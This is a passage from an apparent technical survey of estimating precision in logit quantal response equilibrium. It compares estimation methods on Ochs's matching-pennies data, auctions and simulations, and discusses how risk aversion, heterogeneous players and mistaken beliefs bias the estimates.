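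In the running example, the payoff advantage of Up becomes 5g − 1 and that of Left becomes 1 − 2f. Both are now fixed numbers, so the game becomes two separate decision problems. We choose the λ for which the logit formula best fits the two observed frequencies. This takes a fraction of a second even with thousands of actions.

If the observed frequencies are exactly a logit QRE, Bland and Turocy prove that both methods return those frequencies and the same λ. For example, if row plays Up 5/7 of the time and column plays Left 2/7 of the time, both give a λ of 2.14. If the observed frequencies are not a logit QRE, the empirical-payoff method usually returns probabilities that aren't one either, because each fitted player responds to the observed frequencies rather than to the other player's fitted probabilities.

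When payoffs are fixed, the fitted choices also earn the same total payoff, summed over all players, as the observed choices did against the same opponents. This is because the derivative of ln σⱼ with respect to λ is the payoff of action j minus the player's average payoff, and at the peak of the likelihood these derivatives, weighted by the observed frequencies, add up to zero. If the players together earned no more than they would have by choosing at random, the estimated λ is zero.

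The empirical-payoff method can go badly wrong near a mixed Nash equilibrium. Suppose row plays Up 52% of the time and column plays Left 20.8% of the time, both within two percentage points of the Nash prediction. Up is then better by 0.04 for row, and Right by 0.04 for column. The method gives a λ of about 16, but its fitted frequencies are 66% Up and 34% Left. In an actual logit QRE, a λ of 16 would put both players close to the Nash equilibrium. The estimated λ is large only because the payoff differences are so small that players would need high precision to respond to them noticeably.

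### The closest point on a wrong curve

The likelihood also shows what an estimate means when the model is wrong. Dividing ln L by N and subtracting the part that depends only on the data leaves −D, where

D = f ln(f/p) + (1 − f) ln((1 − f)/(1 − p)) + g ln(g/q) + (1 − g) ln((1 − g)/(1 − q)).

Maximizing the likelihood is the same as minimizing D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the fitted probabilities from the observed frequencies. As the data accumulate, f and g approach the true choice probabilities, and the estimate approaches the λ that minimizes the divergence from them. If the model is right, this is the true λ, and D falls to zero there. A wrong model still has a λ that gives the smallest D, but that value may not match any player's precision.

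Suppose row players have a precision of 1.04 and column players have twice that, 2.08. In equilibrium, row plays Up two-thirds of the time and column plays Left one-third of the time. An analyst with unlimited data who assumes that both have the same precision gets the following results.

| | Precision | Up | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| True play | 1.04 (row), 2.08 (column) | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Equilibrium curve | 1.72 | 72.7% | 31.4% |
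| Observed payoffs | 1.26 | 69.8% | 39.7% |

Both estimates lie between the two true precisions, but neither is their average. The estimates differ because the two methods find the closest point on different curves. More data would make each estimate more stable, but the two would not converge. The usual standard errors would also shrink, since they measure how much λ would vary from sample to sample, not how far the model is from the truth.

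The same can happen with real data. Hoelzemann and colleagues rejected logit for their matching pennies choices, but a researcher could still have fitted a λ to them.

### Ochs's data under both methods

Bland and Turocy applied both methods to the four blocks of Ochs's experiment. Three of the figures below differ from their 2024 draft. For the equilibrium curve in the first block, the draft gives a precision of 1.856 and 61.5% Up, but recalculating gives 1.846 and 61.6%, as Turocy found in 2016. For observed payoffs in the third block, the draft gives 38.3% Left, but recalculating gives 30.6%.

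| Periods | Observed: Up, Left | Equilibrium curve: Up, Left | λ | Observed payoffs: Up, Left | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 52.7%, 36.6% | 61.6%, 38.3% | 1.846 | 55.7%, 48.5% | 1.007 |
| 17–32 | 57.3%, 39.3% | 61.0%, 40.5% | 1.568 | 60.1%, 43.9% | 1.518 |
| 33–48 | 61.0%, 30.2% | 61.4%, 30.1% | 3.306 | 61.7%, 30.6% | 3.344 |
| 49–52 | 45.5%, 28.5% | 50.0%, 20.0% | ∞ | 50.0%, 50.0% | 0 |

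In the third block, play was almost exactly on the equilibrium curve, so the methods agree. In the first block, the equilibrium curve overstates the frequency of Up by nine points, because no logit QRE combines so little Up with so little Left. The empirical-payoff method gets Up nearly right but overstates Left by twelve points, because row players chose Up only slightly more than half the time. This gave column players little reason to prefer Right, and a logit player with such weak incentives would have chosen the two actions almost equally often.

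In the last block, one method gives an estimate of perfectly precise play, and the other gives an estimate of play that ignores payoffs. To see why, we can divide the square of possible outcomes into four regions along the lines p = 1/2 and q = 1/5. Each player's better action is the same throughout a region.

| | Column plays Left more than 20% | Column plays Left less than 20% |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Up more than 50%** | Up and Right | Down and Right |
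| **Row plays Up less than 50%** | Up and Left | Down and Left |

The curve for the empirical-payoff method runs from uniform play towards the corner where both players always choose their better action. In the first three blocks, the better actions were Up and Right, and the players chose each more than half the time. In the last block, row played Up 45.5% of the time, which made Left the better action for column, so the curve runs towards Up and Left. But column chose Left only 28.5% of the time. Because both actions were played less than half the time, every step along the curve moves away from the data, and the closest point is the start, where λ is zero.

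The payoffs support the same conclusion. In the converted units used for these estimates, players in the two roles together earned an average of 0.788 per round. If both had chosen at random against the same opponents, they would have earned 0.815.

The equilibrium curve lies entirely in the region where Up and Right are the better actions, as does every payoff-monotone outcome of this game. The data from the last block are outside that region, and the closest point on the curve is its end at the Nash equilibrium, where λ is infinite. The divergence D is about 0.025 there, compared with 0.100 at uniform play, so Nash describes the data better by this measure. But an infinite λ implies play without errors, which is hard to reconcile with people choosing their worse action more than half the time in both roles.

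The empirical-payoff estimate is sensitive to small changes in the data. If row players had chosen Up 52% of the time and column players had behaved the same, λ would have been about 3 instead of zero. The last block covers only four periods, which is 320 decisions per role if the 1,280 per role over sixteen periods were spread evenly. The standard error of the observed 45.5% would then be 2.8 points if choices were independent, and it is probably larger because the same people chose repeatedly. We therefore can't rule out that row players' underlying rate of choosing Up was slightly above 50%.

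### Which payoffs the players faced

McKelvey and Palfrey estimated the precisions in the table from payoffs in 1982 cents, not from the original game's payoffs of 4 and 1 points. Ochs paid the two roles at different exchange rates, so they multiplied row's points by 0.2785 and column's by 1.1141. Row's 4 points for Up-Left were therefore worth 1.114 cents, the same as column's 1 point.

A common change of units would only rescale λ, but multiplying the two players' payoffs by different numbers changes the equilibrium curve itself. The Nash equilibrium stays at 50% Up and 20% Left, but with a common λ the logit QRE now satisfies

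ln(p/(1 − p)) = 0.2785λ(5q − 1) and ln(q/(1 − q)) = 1.1141λ(1 − 2p).

If we fit the third block with the original points instead, the equilibrium curve gives a λ of about 3.8 and predicts 66% Up and 23% Left. These predictions are off by five and seven percentage points, while those from the converted payoffs are off by less than half a percentage point. The two methods' estimates of λ are also no longer similar, since the empirical-payoff method gives only about 1.3 with the original points.

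The first block changes even more. With the original points, its likelihood has two peaks, a higher one at a λ of about 0.11, where the fitted players choose almost at random, and a lower one near 10, close to the Nash equilibrium. The equilibrium curve in this game is shaped like a C and the data lie inside it, so a point on either arm can be closer to the data than the points between the arms. A program that stops at the first peak it finds might report either one, depending on where it starts.

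The exchange rates may also explain why dividing row's payoffs by four made the two roles look about equally precise in the third block. Players may have judged payoffs relative to the largest prize, or they may have responded to the money they were paid, since a point was worth a quarter as much to row as to column. Neither reason explains why row players still look noisier in the first two blocks.

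### How far estimates stray when the model is right

Simulations can show how well the methods work without misspecification. Turocy generated 100 datasets from the converted game, each with 50 plays of a logit QRE at λ = 1.5. The equilibrium-curve estimates averaged 1.50, but they ranged from 0 to 5.2, and only half were between 1.05 and 1.88. The empirical-payoff estimates averaged 1.35 and were lower than the equilibrium-curve estimates in 86 of the datasets. Fifty plays are therefore too few to distinguish a precision of 1 from a precision of 2 with any confidence.

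Bland and Turocy ran a similar test on a sealed-bid auction from an earlier experiment. Two bidders each learn privately what an object is worth to them and bid a whole number from 0 to 6. In one version, the possible values are 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 11, and in the other, each value except 0 is one higher. Bland and Turocy simulated 200 datasets for each combination of version and precision, with 40 bids for each value.

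| True λ | Version | Median from equilibrium curve | Median from observed payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Low values | 1.99 | 1.94 |
| 2 | High values | 2.01 | 1.93 |
| 16 | Low values | 16.1 | 12.9 |
| 16 | High values | 16.2 | 15.0 |

When simulated bidders have the same precision (λ = 16) in both versions, the empirical-payoff method estimates a lower precision in the low-value version. An experimenter could mistake this difference for a treatment effect. The method can also bias estimates of other parameters. When Bland and Turocy added a pleasure from winning worth 1 unit, the empirical-payoff method estimated it at 0.96 in the low-value version at λ = 16, while the equilibrium-curve method gave 1.00.

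One study found that the empirical-payoff method underestimates precision in most of the games examined, but tends to overestimate it in some games constructed for the study. The study recommends the equilibrium curve for two-player games, where it is seldom too slow to compute. Bland used the empirical-payoff method in a 2019 paper and later warned, in the textbook chapter *Application*, that it can produce unreliable results.

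### Games with several equilibria

If a game has several QRE at the same λ, the probability of the data at that λ depends on which equilibrium people are playing. Researchers often consider only the principal branch, which is a mistake if people are playing an equilibrium on another one. A program can also follow the other branches, but it needs a starting point on each one. *Approximate computation and estimation of quantal response equilibrium through simulation* (Bland, 2026) proposes a way to search for equilibria without a starting point and illustrates it with an asymmetric game of chicken.

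| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 0 | 6, 1 |
| **Down** | 1, 14 | 2, 2 |

The principal branch leads to the Nash equilibrium in which row plays Down and column plays Left. Another branch connects the Up-Right equilibrium to a mixed-strategy equilibrium. At λ = 1.5, there are three logit QRE, one on the principal branch and two on the other.

For any combination of choice probabilities σ, we can easily compute the logit response and check how far it is from σ. Bland turns this distance into a probability density proportional to

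exp(−w × (squared distance between σ and the logit response to σ)).

The distance is zero at a QRE and positive everywhere else, so the density has equally high peaks at all the equilibria. Bland explores the density with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random search that tends to stay where the density is high. The search moves far from any equilibrium if w is small. A large w keeps it close to one, but it may then never reach another, so Bland runs several searches from different starting points.

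To estimate λ, Bland multiplies this density by the likelihood of the data and by a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each λ was before the data were seen. In one hypothetical dataset of 100 decisions per role, row players chose Up 25% of the time and column players chose Left 90% of the time. Three of four searches settled on the principal branch and estimated λ at between 0.41 and 0.45. The fourth got stuck on the other branch, where it estimated λ at 3.17 and the probability of Up at 90%. A standard check for disagreement between searches detected the problem, and the fourth result could be discarded because its density was far lower. Bland also tried a sampler in which each search can use the positions of the others to jump between branches, and all of its searches found the region near the data.

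Bland doesn't recommend simulation where curve-following works well, because it is slower and less exact. Simulation also finds an equilibrium for a single set of choice frequencies, so it can't by itself detect that different groups played different equilibria. In the stag hunt with a safe payoff of 3, suppose everyone has a precision of 4, but half of the groups hunt 97% of the time and the other half almost never do. If we pool the groups, people hunt about 49% of the time, and both the equilibrium curve and the empirical-payoff method fit this frequency exactly with a λ of about 0.05 instead of 4. The two methods can therefore agree without either finding the players' actual precision.

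### Precision as a score of rationality

Although λ runs from random choice to best response, it is not a reliable score of how rational players are, because its estimate can be high even when they usually choose the worse action. On the equilibrium curve, the estimate for Ochs's subjects rose from 1.6 in the second block to 3.3 in the third and then to infinity, which could suggest learning. But in the last block, players in both roles chose their worse action more often than their better one.

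Comparing scores between games is even harder. The payoffs must be in the same units, and even then the same λ may not describe both games. Players can have a low score without making any mistakes if they differ from one another or care about something other than the stated payoffs, such as avoiding risk.

Some researchers have also used λ to score language models. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, checked their earlier results against the raw transcripts and withdrew several of them. They had reported a λ of 1.10 for Moonshot's Kimi K2 in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In 1,498 of its 1,920 recorded moves, the model had reached its output length limit and returned an empty answer. The software recorded each empty answer as a refusal to cooperate, so the estimate mostly described that default.

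Five other models gave usable answers in a bluffing game, with λ estimates from 0.53 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.11 for GPT-4o-mini. However, the payoff formula used to fit λ differed from the one in the game the models played. A fixed bluffing rate for each model predicted new choices at least as well as any QRE that Pechon-Elkins and Chun tried. The estimates also depend on the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a language model picks its words. If a model's choices followed the logit rule exactly, halving the temperature would double its λ without changing anything else about the model.

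## Preferences and differences between players mistaken for noise

An estimate of λ depends on the payoffs the analyst puts into the model. If players care about something else, such as risk or their opponent's earnings, some of their deliberate choices will look like errors and distort the estimate. Fitting one λ to players with different precisions also distorts it.

### Curved utility and concern for others

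A risk-averse person prefers a sure amount of money to a gamble with the same average payoff. Economists often model this by giving an amount x the utility x^(1 − r), where r is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. At r = 0, the person cares only about the average payoff. At r = 0.5, utility is the square root of the amount, so 4 points are worth only twice as much as 1 point.

Suppose the row player in the running example has r = 0.5. The prize for Up-Left is worth 2 instead of 4, and the advantage of Up over Down is 3q − 1 instead of 5q − 1. If column plays Left 40% of the time, the advantage is 0.2, and a row player with a λ of 3 plays Up 65% of the time. An analyst who assumes that row cares only about average points calculates an advantage of 1 and estimates that λ is 0.6. If column plays Left 30% of the time, Up is slightly worse than Down for this row player, who plays Up 43%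 of the time. The analyst still calculates that Up is better, so the best estimate of λ is zero.

Column players can earn only 0 or 1, so the curvature of their utility doesn't affect their choices. Risk aversion could therefore explain why Ochs's row players looked noisier than his column players. In the second block, the precision calculated from points is 0.3 for row and 3.0 for column. Replacing points with their square roots (r = 0.5) raises row's figure to 1.6. But r = 0.5 fits the third block poorly. Column players chose Left only 30% of the time, which would make Up the worse action for a row player with that r, yet row players chose Up 61% of the time.

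Concern for the opponent can have a similar effect. Suppose column adds a fraction a of row's payoff to its own. The advantage of Left becomes

1 − 2p + a(5p − 1).

If row plays Up 60% of the time, this advantage is −0.2 for a selfish column player but only −0.1 when a = 0.05. An analyst who ignores column's concern for row will estimate column's precision at half its true value. If column is envious, with a = −0.05, the advantage is −0.3, and an analyst who ignores the envy will estimate the precision at 1.5 times its true value.

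### A game with a safe choice

In the running example, risk aversion and errors can both explain why column plays Left more than 20% of the time. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, tested a game in which the effects of the two are easier to separate. Payoffs are in cents.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 200, 160 | 160, 10 |
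| **Down** | 370, 200 | 10, 370 |

Up and Left are the safe actions because they pay either 160 or 200, while Down and Right pay either 10 or 370. In the only Nash equilibrium for players who maximize their average earnings, row plays Up 53% of the time and column plays Right 53% of the time.

If each player chooses the better action more often, errors alone can't make column choose Right less than half the time. If column did, Down would be better for row, so row would play Up less than half the time. But then Right would be better for column, who would choose it more than half the time, a contradiction.

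The experiment had 68 subjects in six sessions, and each subject played one role for ten rounds against randomly matched opponents. Column players chose Right 35% of the time overall and less than half the time in every session. Row players chose Up 47% of the time. If we fit a logit QRE to these frequencies without allowing for risk aversion, the best λ is zero. The subjects would then appear to ignore payoffs, even though column players consistently favored one action.

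With risk aversion, the estimates are r = 0.44 and a precision of 6.7, on a scale where 10 cents has a utility of 0 and 370 cents has a utility of 1. In the resulting QRE, row plays Up 47% of the time and column plays Right 35% of the time, the same as in the data. Risk aversion without errors would give 37% for both Up and Right, so it doesn't explain row's behaviour by itself.

This perfect fit is weak evidence, because the model has two parameters and the data consist of two frequencies. A critic could say that adding a parameter for tastes can rescue QRE from almost any failure. The best reply is that estimates of r from different experiments are similar.

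| Data | Risk aversion r | Standard error | Precision λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ochs's three matching pennies games | 0.42 | 0.06 | 100 |
| The game with safe actions | 0.44 | 0.07 | 6.7 |
| Four games of McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber | 0.43 | 0.02 | 24 |
| Choices between lotteries | 0.31 | 0.03 | – |

The lottery choices are the most useful check because they involve no opponent. The subjects who played the game with safe actions also made ten choices between a safer lottery paying 200 or 160 cents and a riskier one paying 370 or 10 cents, with the chance of the larger prize rising from 10% to 100%. They chose the safer lottery 54% of the time. Goeree and colleagues used the risk aversion and error parameters from these choices to predict play in the game, and the prediction was close to the observed frequencies.

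But λ varies fifteenfold between the games. Goeree and colleagues suspect that differences in payoff scales, subjects and procedures are the cause. So the agreement between experiments supports the estimate of risk aversion, but it gives no reason to apply the λ estimated in one game to another.

It is also unclear whether r measures risk aversion in Ochs's games. He paid subjects in lottery tickets for a cash prize, so each point raised the chance of winning by the same amount. In theory, this makes risk aversion irrelevant, and r should be zero. Goeree and colleagues conclude that the method failed to remove risk aversion. Players may instead give too little weight to large payoffs for some other reason, such as judging them relative to the largest prize. A model in which players misjudge probabilities fits Ochs's data almost as well as the risk-aversion model (log-likelihoods of −2,075.1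 and −2,071.9). But it requires players to underweight small probabilities, and other research usually finds that people overweight them.

Risk aversion could also explain the small effect of payoff size that McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber found. When they multiplied the row player's payoffs by four and kept the column player's the same, the frequency of Up fell only from 63% to 59%, and the frequency of Left stayed at about 25%. At r = 0.43, multiplying money by four multiplies utility by only about 2.2, and the fitted QRE predicts almost no change in play. McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber had instead attributed the result to differences between subjects.

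### Overbidding in auctions

In a first-price sealed-bid auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their bid. Bidders in experiments usually bid more than the Nash equilibrium predicts for people who care only about average profit. In 1989 Glenn Harrison objected that this overbidding might not mean much, because bidding somewhat too high costs very little.

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Quantal Response Equilibrium and Overbidding in Private-Value Auctions*, tested this by changing the cost of overbidding without changing the Nash bids. Their two-bidder auction, which Bland and Turocy later simulated, has a low-value and a high-value version. In both, the Nash bids for the six possible values, from lowest to highest, are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.

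One example is a bidder with the fourth-lowest value (6 in the low-value version and 7 in the high-value version), who has a Nash bid of 3 and faces an opponent who makes the Nash bids.

| Bid | Expected profit if the value is 6 | Expected profit if the value is 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.67 | 2.08 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 2.33 |
| 4 | 1.50 | 2.25 |

With a value of 6, bidding one too low costs 0.08 and bidding one too high costs 0.25. With a value of 7, these costs are reversed. If only errors caused departures from Nash, we would expect more underbidding than overbidding in the low-value version, at least against such an opponent.

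Subjects overbid in both versions, but more often in the high-value version, where it cost less. Payoff-sensitive errors would produce this difference, but the overbidding in the low-value version requires another explanation. Risk aversion provides one, since risk-averse bidders accept a smaller profit for a better chance of winning. The estimate of r was 0.52 (standard error 0.10), and Goeree and colleagues found that the estimated noise and risk aversion were consistent across the two versions. A model in which bidders enjoy winning for its own sake fitted significantly worse.

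A model of misjudged probabilities fitted about as well as risk aversion, and the formula for a bid's value shows why. Suppose a bidder with value v bids b and wins with probability P. A risk-averse bidder ranks bids by P(v − b)^(1 − r). A bidder who cares only about average profit, but treats P as if it were P^δ, ranks them by P^δ(v − b). Raising this to the power 1/δ gives P(v − b)^(1/δ) and doesn't change the ranking, so the two bidders rank all bids identically when 1/δ = 1 − r. At r = 0.52, δ is about 2.1. Turocy and Cason (2015), in *Bidding in first-price and second-price interdependent-values auctions*, likewise note that first-price auctions are poorly suited to telling these explanations apart. They mention regret as another candidate, since a bidder may mind losing a profitable auction more than paying too much in one.

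Estimated risk aversion was less stable in another auction experiment. *Are Structural Estimates of Auction Models Reasonable?* (Bajari and Hortacsu, 2003) analyzes data from an experiment in which each subject submitted one bid to be used if there were three bidders and another if there were six. Each subject valued the object the same in both cases, so if risk aversion explained the overbidding, both sets of bids should give the same r. The estimates from the three-bidder bids were near 0.5, but those from the six-bidder bids were mostly lower, and several were not significantly different from zero. The estimates came from a model of Nash equilibrium bidding without logit errors, so they could partly reflect mistakes.

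### Inferring payoffs from play

In the laboratory, the experimenter at least knows how much money is at stake. Outside the laboratory, researchers often want to infer the payoffs from play, such as how much a bidder values an object. They must then decide how much of the behaviour to attribute to error.

Suppose we know everything about the running example except row's payoff x for Up-Left. In a logit QRE, the log odds of Up equal λ(xq − (1 − q)), so

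x = [1 − q + ln(p/(1 − p))/λ] / q.

Assuming the wrong precision, λ, leads to a wrong estimate of payoffs. For the third block of Ochs's data, where the true payoff is 4, assuming a λ of 0.5 gives an estimate of 5.3, a λ of 1 gives 3.8, and a λ of 3.3 gives 2.8. Assuming error-free Nash play gives 2.3.

Noti (2021), in *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics*, tested this procedure on the twelve games of Selten and Chmura. For each of 108 sessions, Noti hid one of the game's eight payoffs at a time and estimated it from the observed frequencies and the other payoffs. The payoffs ranged from 0 to 22.

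| Method | Root mean squared error | Estimates within 3 of the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Quantal regret | 2.32 | 81% |
| Action-sampling equilibrium | 2.39 | 85% |
| Payoff-sampling equilibrium | 2.59 | 85% |
| Impulse balance equilibrium | 2.81 | 82% |
| Logit QRE | 2.82 | 83% |
| Nash equilibrium | 3.41 | 69% |

Quantal regret assumes only that players are more likely to behave in ways that, in hindsight, they could have improved little by playing one action throughout. Its errors are rarely very large, while QRE, impulse balance and the two sampling methods are more often close but sometimes have large errors. QRE is significantly better than Nash equilibrium, and it does not differ statistically significantly from quantal regret or the two sampling methods.

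The comparison probably makes QRE look better than it would in practice, because Noti set λ to 1.05, the value that best fitted these same games when all the payoffs were known. An analyst who doesn't know the payoffs would have to estimate λ too. The sampling methods had a similar advantage.

Precision and payoffs are difficult to estimate together because raising either can have the same effect on choices. If every payoff is the number of units received times an unknown value v, logit choices depend only on the precision λ times v. A precision of 1 and a value of 10 then give the same choices as a precision of 2 and a value of 5. Chui, Hartline and Wright (2023), in *Non-Strategic Econometrics (for Initial Play)*, separated the two by including payments of known amounts in the payoffs. When they left the payments out, some estimates of v were wrong by a factor of about ten.

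The data came from people recruited online, who played 24 games that were new to them, with three actions per player. Participants saw only their total payoffs. The researchers then split these totals into units and payments in many ways to test the methods for several true values of v. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the true value.

| Model | v = 5 | v = 20 | v = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
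| Nash equilibrium | 1,041% | 64% | 20% |
| Logit QRE | 14% | 11% | 10% |
| Logit QRE with some random players | 827% | 37% | 10% |
| Logit QRE with some rule followers | 8% | 6% | 7% |

The rule followers in the last model favor actions with, for example, the highest possible payoff, the best worst case or the most equal outcome, without considering what their opponents will do. Including them reduced the error in the payoff estimates at every value of v, but including players who choose at random made the estimates much worse when v was small. One likely reason is that random players can account for most of the poor choices, so the model can treat everyone else as nearly error-free.

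Bajari and Hortacsu found a similar problem in auctions. Bids from a single kind of auction aren't enough to estimate both the bidders' values and their precision, because suitable values could explain the same bids without any errors. Comparing auctions with three and six bidders makes it possible to estimate both, if the distribution of values stays the same. But when the researchers added risk aversion to QRE and had to estimate the values as well, the fit was extremely poor. Goeree and colleagues had avoided this difficulty by treating the values as known.

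Allowing for differences between bidders helped more. A Nash model that assumed all bidders were alike gave many estimated values between $30 and $40 in the three-bidder auctions, although no true value in the experiment exceeded $30. When Bajari and Hortacsu let each bidder have a different distribution of bids, and assumed that the other bidders took this into account, the estimates were close to the true values.

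### One precision for two kinds of player

Suppose everyone in a population follows the logit rule with a fixed precision, which is 0.2 for half of them and 3 for the other half. If one of two actions is better by 1, the first group chooses it 55% of the time and the second group 95% of the time, for an average of 75%. A single logit player would need a precision of about 1.1 to match that average. If the gap is 2, the two groups choose the better action 60% and almost 100% of the time, and a single player would need a precision of 0.69 to match their average.

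| Payoff gap | Better action, whole population | Fitted common precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54.0% | 1.59 |
| 1 | 75.1% | 1.11 |
| 2 | 79.8% | 0.69 |
| 4 | 84.5% | 0.42 |
| 10 | 94.0% | 0.28 |

Once the gap is large, the precise players hardly ever make mistakes, so almost all the remaining mistakes come from the imprecise half. An analyst who estimated λ separately at each gap would therefore see it fall towards that half's precision of 0.2 as the gap grew, and might wrongly conclude that people become less careful when more is at stake.

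Differences between subjects could therefore explain the findings of McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber. A single λ estimated at a payoff gap of 1 predicts that multiplying the payoffs by four will raise the better action's share from 75% to 99%, but in the mixed population the share rises only to 84.5%. Risk aversion also weakens the effect of larger payoffs, so we may not be able to tell which explanation is right from the whole group's choice frequencies.

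Golman (2011), in *Homogeneity Bias in Models of Discrete Choice with Bounded Rationality*, proves that when there are two actions, the fitted common λ is lower than the average of the individual precisions (1.6 in the example), unless everyone has the same precision. This holds for logit, probit and any other rule of this kind in which the distribution of the difference between the random terms has a single peak at zero.

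Research that ignores differences in precision between players tends to underestimate how precise people are on average, because extra precision has diminishing returns. Raising a player's precision, λ, from 0 to 1 improves their choices more than raising it from 2 to 3. A population with precisions of 0.2 and 3 therefore makes more mistakes than one in which everyone has 1.6, so a single λ fitted to this population must be below 1.6 to match those mistakes. As the payoff gap approaches zero, choice probabilities rise almost linearly with λ, and the bias disappears. As the gap grows without limit, the fitted precision approaches a value no higher than the geometric mean of the individual precisions, which is 0.77 here. In the logit case, it falls to the lowest precision in the population.

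### Whether one response function can represent everyone

The average of many people's choices also responds to payoffs, so a single quantal response function might still describe the population correctly. Golman (2011), in *Quantal Response Equilibria with Heterogeneous Agents*, calls an imaginary player with this function a representative agent. Such an agent always exists if the population contains finitely many types. With infinitely many types, the average distribution of errors may not have a mean, and one has to relax the usual requirement of a zero mean.

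The representative agent for a mixture of logit players is not a logit player. If three actions are worth 2, 1 and 0 to the population in the example, it chooses them 67.6%, 18.8% and 13.6% of the time. Each action is worth 1 more than the next, so a logit player's odds of choosing the best over the middle would equal the odds of choosing the middle over the worst. But the population's odds are 3.6 to 1 in the first case, which implies a precision of 1.28, and 1.4 to 1 in the second, which implies 0.33. Precise players seldom choose either of the two worse actions, so the second odds reflect almost entirely the choices of imprecise players. The best-fitting single precision, 0.92, predicts 64%, 26% and 10%.

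Removing the worst action reduces the population's odds of choosing the best action over the middle one from 3.6 to 3.0, even though each individual's odds stay the same. An analyst might take this as evidence that people's random terms are correlated across actions, when the terms are independent for every person.

Pooling data from people who differ in how noisy they are can make the random terms for different actions dependent. If a randomly chosen person has a very large random term for one action, that person is probably one of the noisy ones, so the terms for the other actions are likely to be large in size too. Golman proves that with at least four actions, independent and identically distributed errors cannot produce the representative agent's choices if individuals differ in the distribution of the differences between their random terms. With three actions they usually can't, and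 with two they always can. Researchers who fit pooled data should therefore allow for dependent errors, even if they believe that each person's errors are independent.

Even with this concession, the model can still rule out some behavior, contrary to what the theorem by Haile and colleagues might suggest. If each individual's response function has the four properties of regular QRE, the average has them too. For example, if everyone chooses better actions more often, so does the population. Golman therefore recommends placing these conditions directly on the response function instead of requiring a particular distribution of errors. In an asymmetric game, the row and column populations may still need different representative agents.

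### Heterogeneous QRE

To learn how people differ, we have to include the differences in the model. *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies* (Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer, 2009) does this by letting logit precision vary between players. All players know the distribution of precisions. In equilibrium, each player gives a logit response to the average behaviour of opponents drawn from this distribution.

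For the running example, suppose again that half of the players in each role have a precision of 0.2 and half have 3. The condition for row is

p = ½L(0.2(5q − 1)) + ½L(3(5q − 1)),

where L(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The condition for column is the same, with q on the left and 1 − 2p in place of 5q − 1. The solution is as follows.

| | Up | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Players with a precision of 0.2 | 54% | 48% |
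| Players with a precision of 3 | 90% | 21% |
| Everyone | 71.8% | 34.6% |
| Logit QRE with a common precision of 1.4 | 73.2% | 34.3% |

The ordinary logit QRE in the last row comes within 1.5 percentage points of the overall frequencies, although no player has a precision near 1.4. A good fit to pooled data from one game is therefore poor evidence that players are alike. Records of each person's choices over many rounds would show how players differ, since some row players would choose Up nine times in ten and others barely more than half the time.

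Rogers and colleagues ran experiments to compare this model with one in which players underestimate the precision of others. They found significant evidence that choices respond to payoffs with some randomness and that, in some of the games, people differ in how strongly they respond. Golman reports that allowing for these differences improved the fit to data pooled across games.

A spread in estimated precisions doesn't necessarily mean that players differ in how many mistakes they make. In the running example, suppose column plays Left 40% of the time and two row players both have a precision of 3, but one cares only about average points and the other has r = 0.5. They play Up 95% and 65% of the time, respectively. An analyst who treats both as indifferent to risk will estimate precisions of 3 and 0.6, and will mistake their different attitudes to risk for a difference in error rates.

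Differences in taste of this size are realistic. In the lottery choices collected by Goeree and colleagues, about 14% of subjects seemed to seek risk, 16% were close to risk-neutral, and the rest were risk-averse to varying degrees. When the researchers allowed r to vary between players in the game with safe actions, its estimated mean was 0.55 and its variance 0.40, compared with an estimate of 0.44 when they assumed all players had the same r.

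## When beliefs about other people's errors are wrong

Ordinary and heterogeneous QRE both assume that players know how often others take each action, errors included. Players who are wrong about this respond to expected payoffs that differ from those the analyst calculates, and the analyst may mistake the difference for noise.

### How much QRE asks players to know

Goeree and Louis argue that QRE asks more of players' beliefs than Nash equilibrium does. They use this game.

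| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Down** | 4, 5 | 3, 8 |

Down is better for row and Right is better for column whatever the other player does, so the players can reach the Nash equilibrium with any beliefs. In a logit QRE, row's play also depends on the size of Down's advantage, which is 1 + 2p, where p is the probability of Left. At λ = 1, row plays Up 24% of the time and column plays Left 7% of the time. If row expected column to play Left half the time, row would play Up only 12% of the time. If row never expected Left, that would rise to 27%. Any change in beliefs changes play, so only one belief is consistent with the equilibrium.

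Players might learn each other's frequencies from experience, without solving any equations, but inexperienced players would have to work them out by reasoning. Liu and Maccheroni study what players can work out this way if the random terms are private tastes with a distribution that everyone knows. They assume that everyone is rational given those tastes, everyone believes that the others are, everyone believes that everyone believes this, and so on.

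We can apply their method to the running example. At λ = 1, column plays Left between 27% and 73% of the time, whatever column believes about row. Row can work this out, so row plays Up between 59% and 93% of the time. This in turn narrows the range for Left to 30% to 46%. Repeating the argument leads to the QRE, with 72% Up and 39% Left. At λ = 3, the ranges soon stop narrowing, at 9% to almost 100% for Up and 5% to 92% for Left. More precise players react more strongly to their beliefs, so they can infer less about what others will do from the error distribution.

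### Two precisions for each player

One way to relax the assumption is to give each player two parameters, one for the player's own precision and one for the precision the player attributes to others. Weizsäcker (2003), in *Ignoring the rationality of others*, estimated such models on three experimental data sets, allowing both parameters to vary between subjects. On average, subjects played as if they significantly underestimated their opponents' precision. He inferred this from their choices, so this finding depends on the logit form being right.

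Suppose both players in the running example have a precision of 3, but each thinks the other has a precision of 0.5. Each imagines a QRE between a player with a precision of 3 and one with a precision of 0.5, and plays their own part in it. Each imagined QRE is still a fixed point, but the two players imagine different ones, and neither matches how the pair actually plays.

| | Up | Left |
|---|---|---|
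| QRE with correct beliefs, λ = 3 | 68% | 25% |
| What the opponent expects | 60% | 39% |
| What the players do | 95% | 36% |

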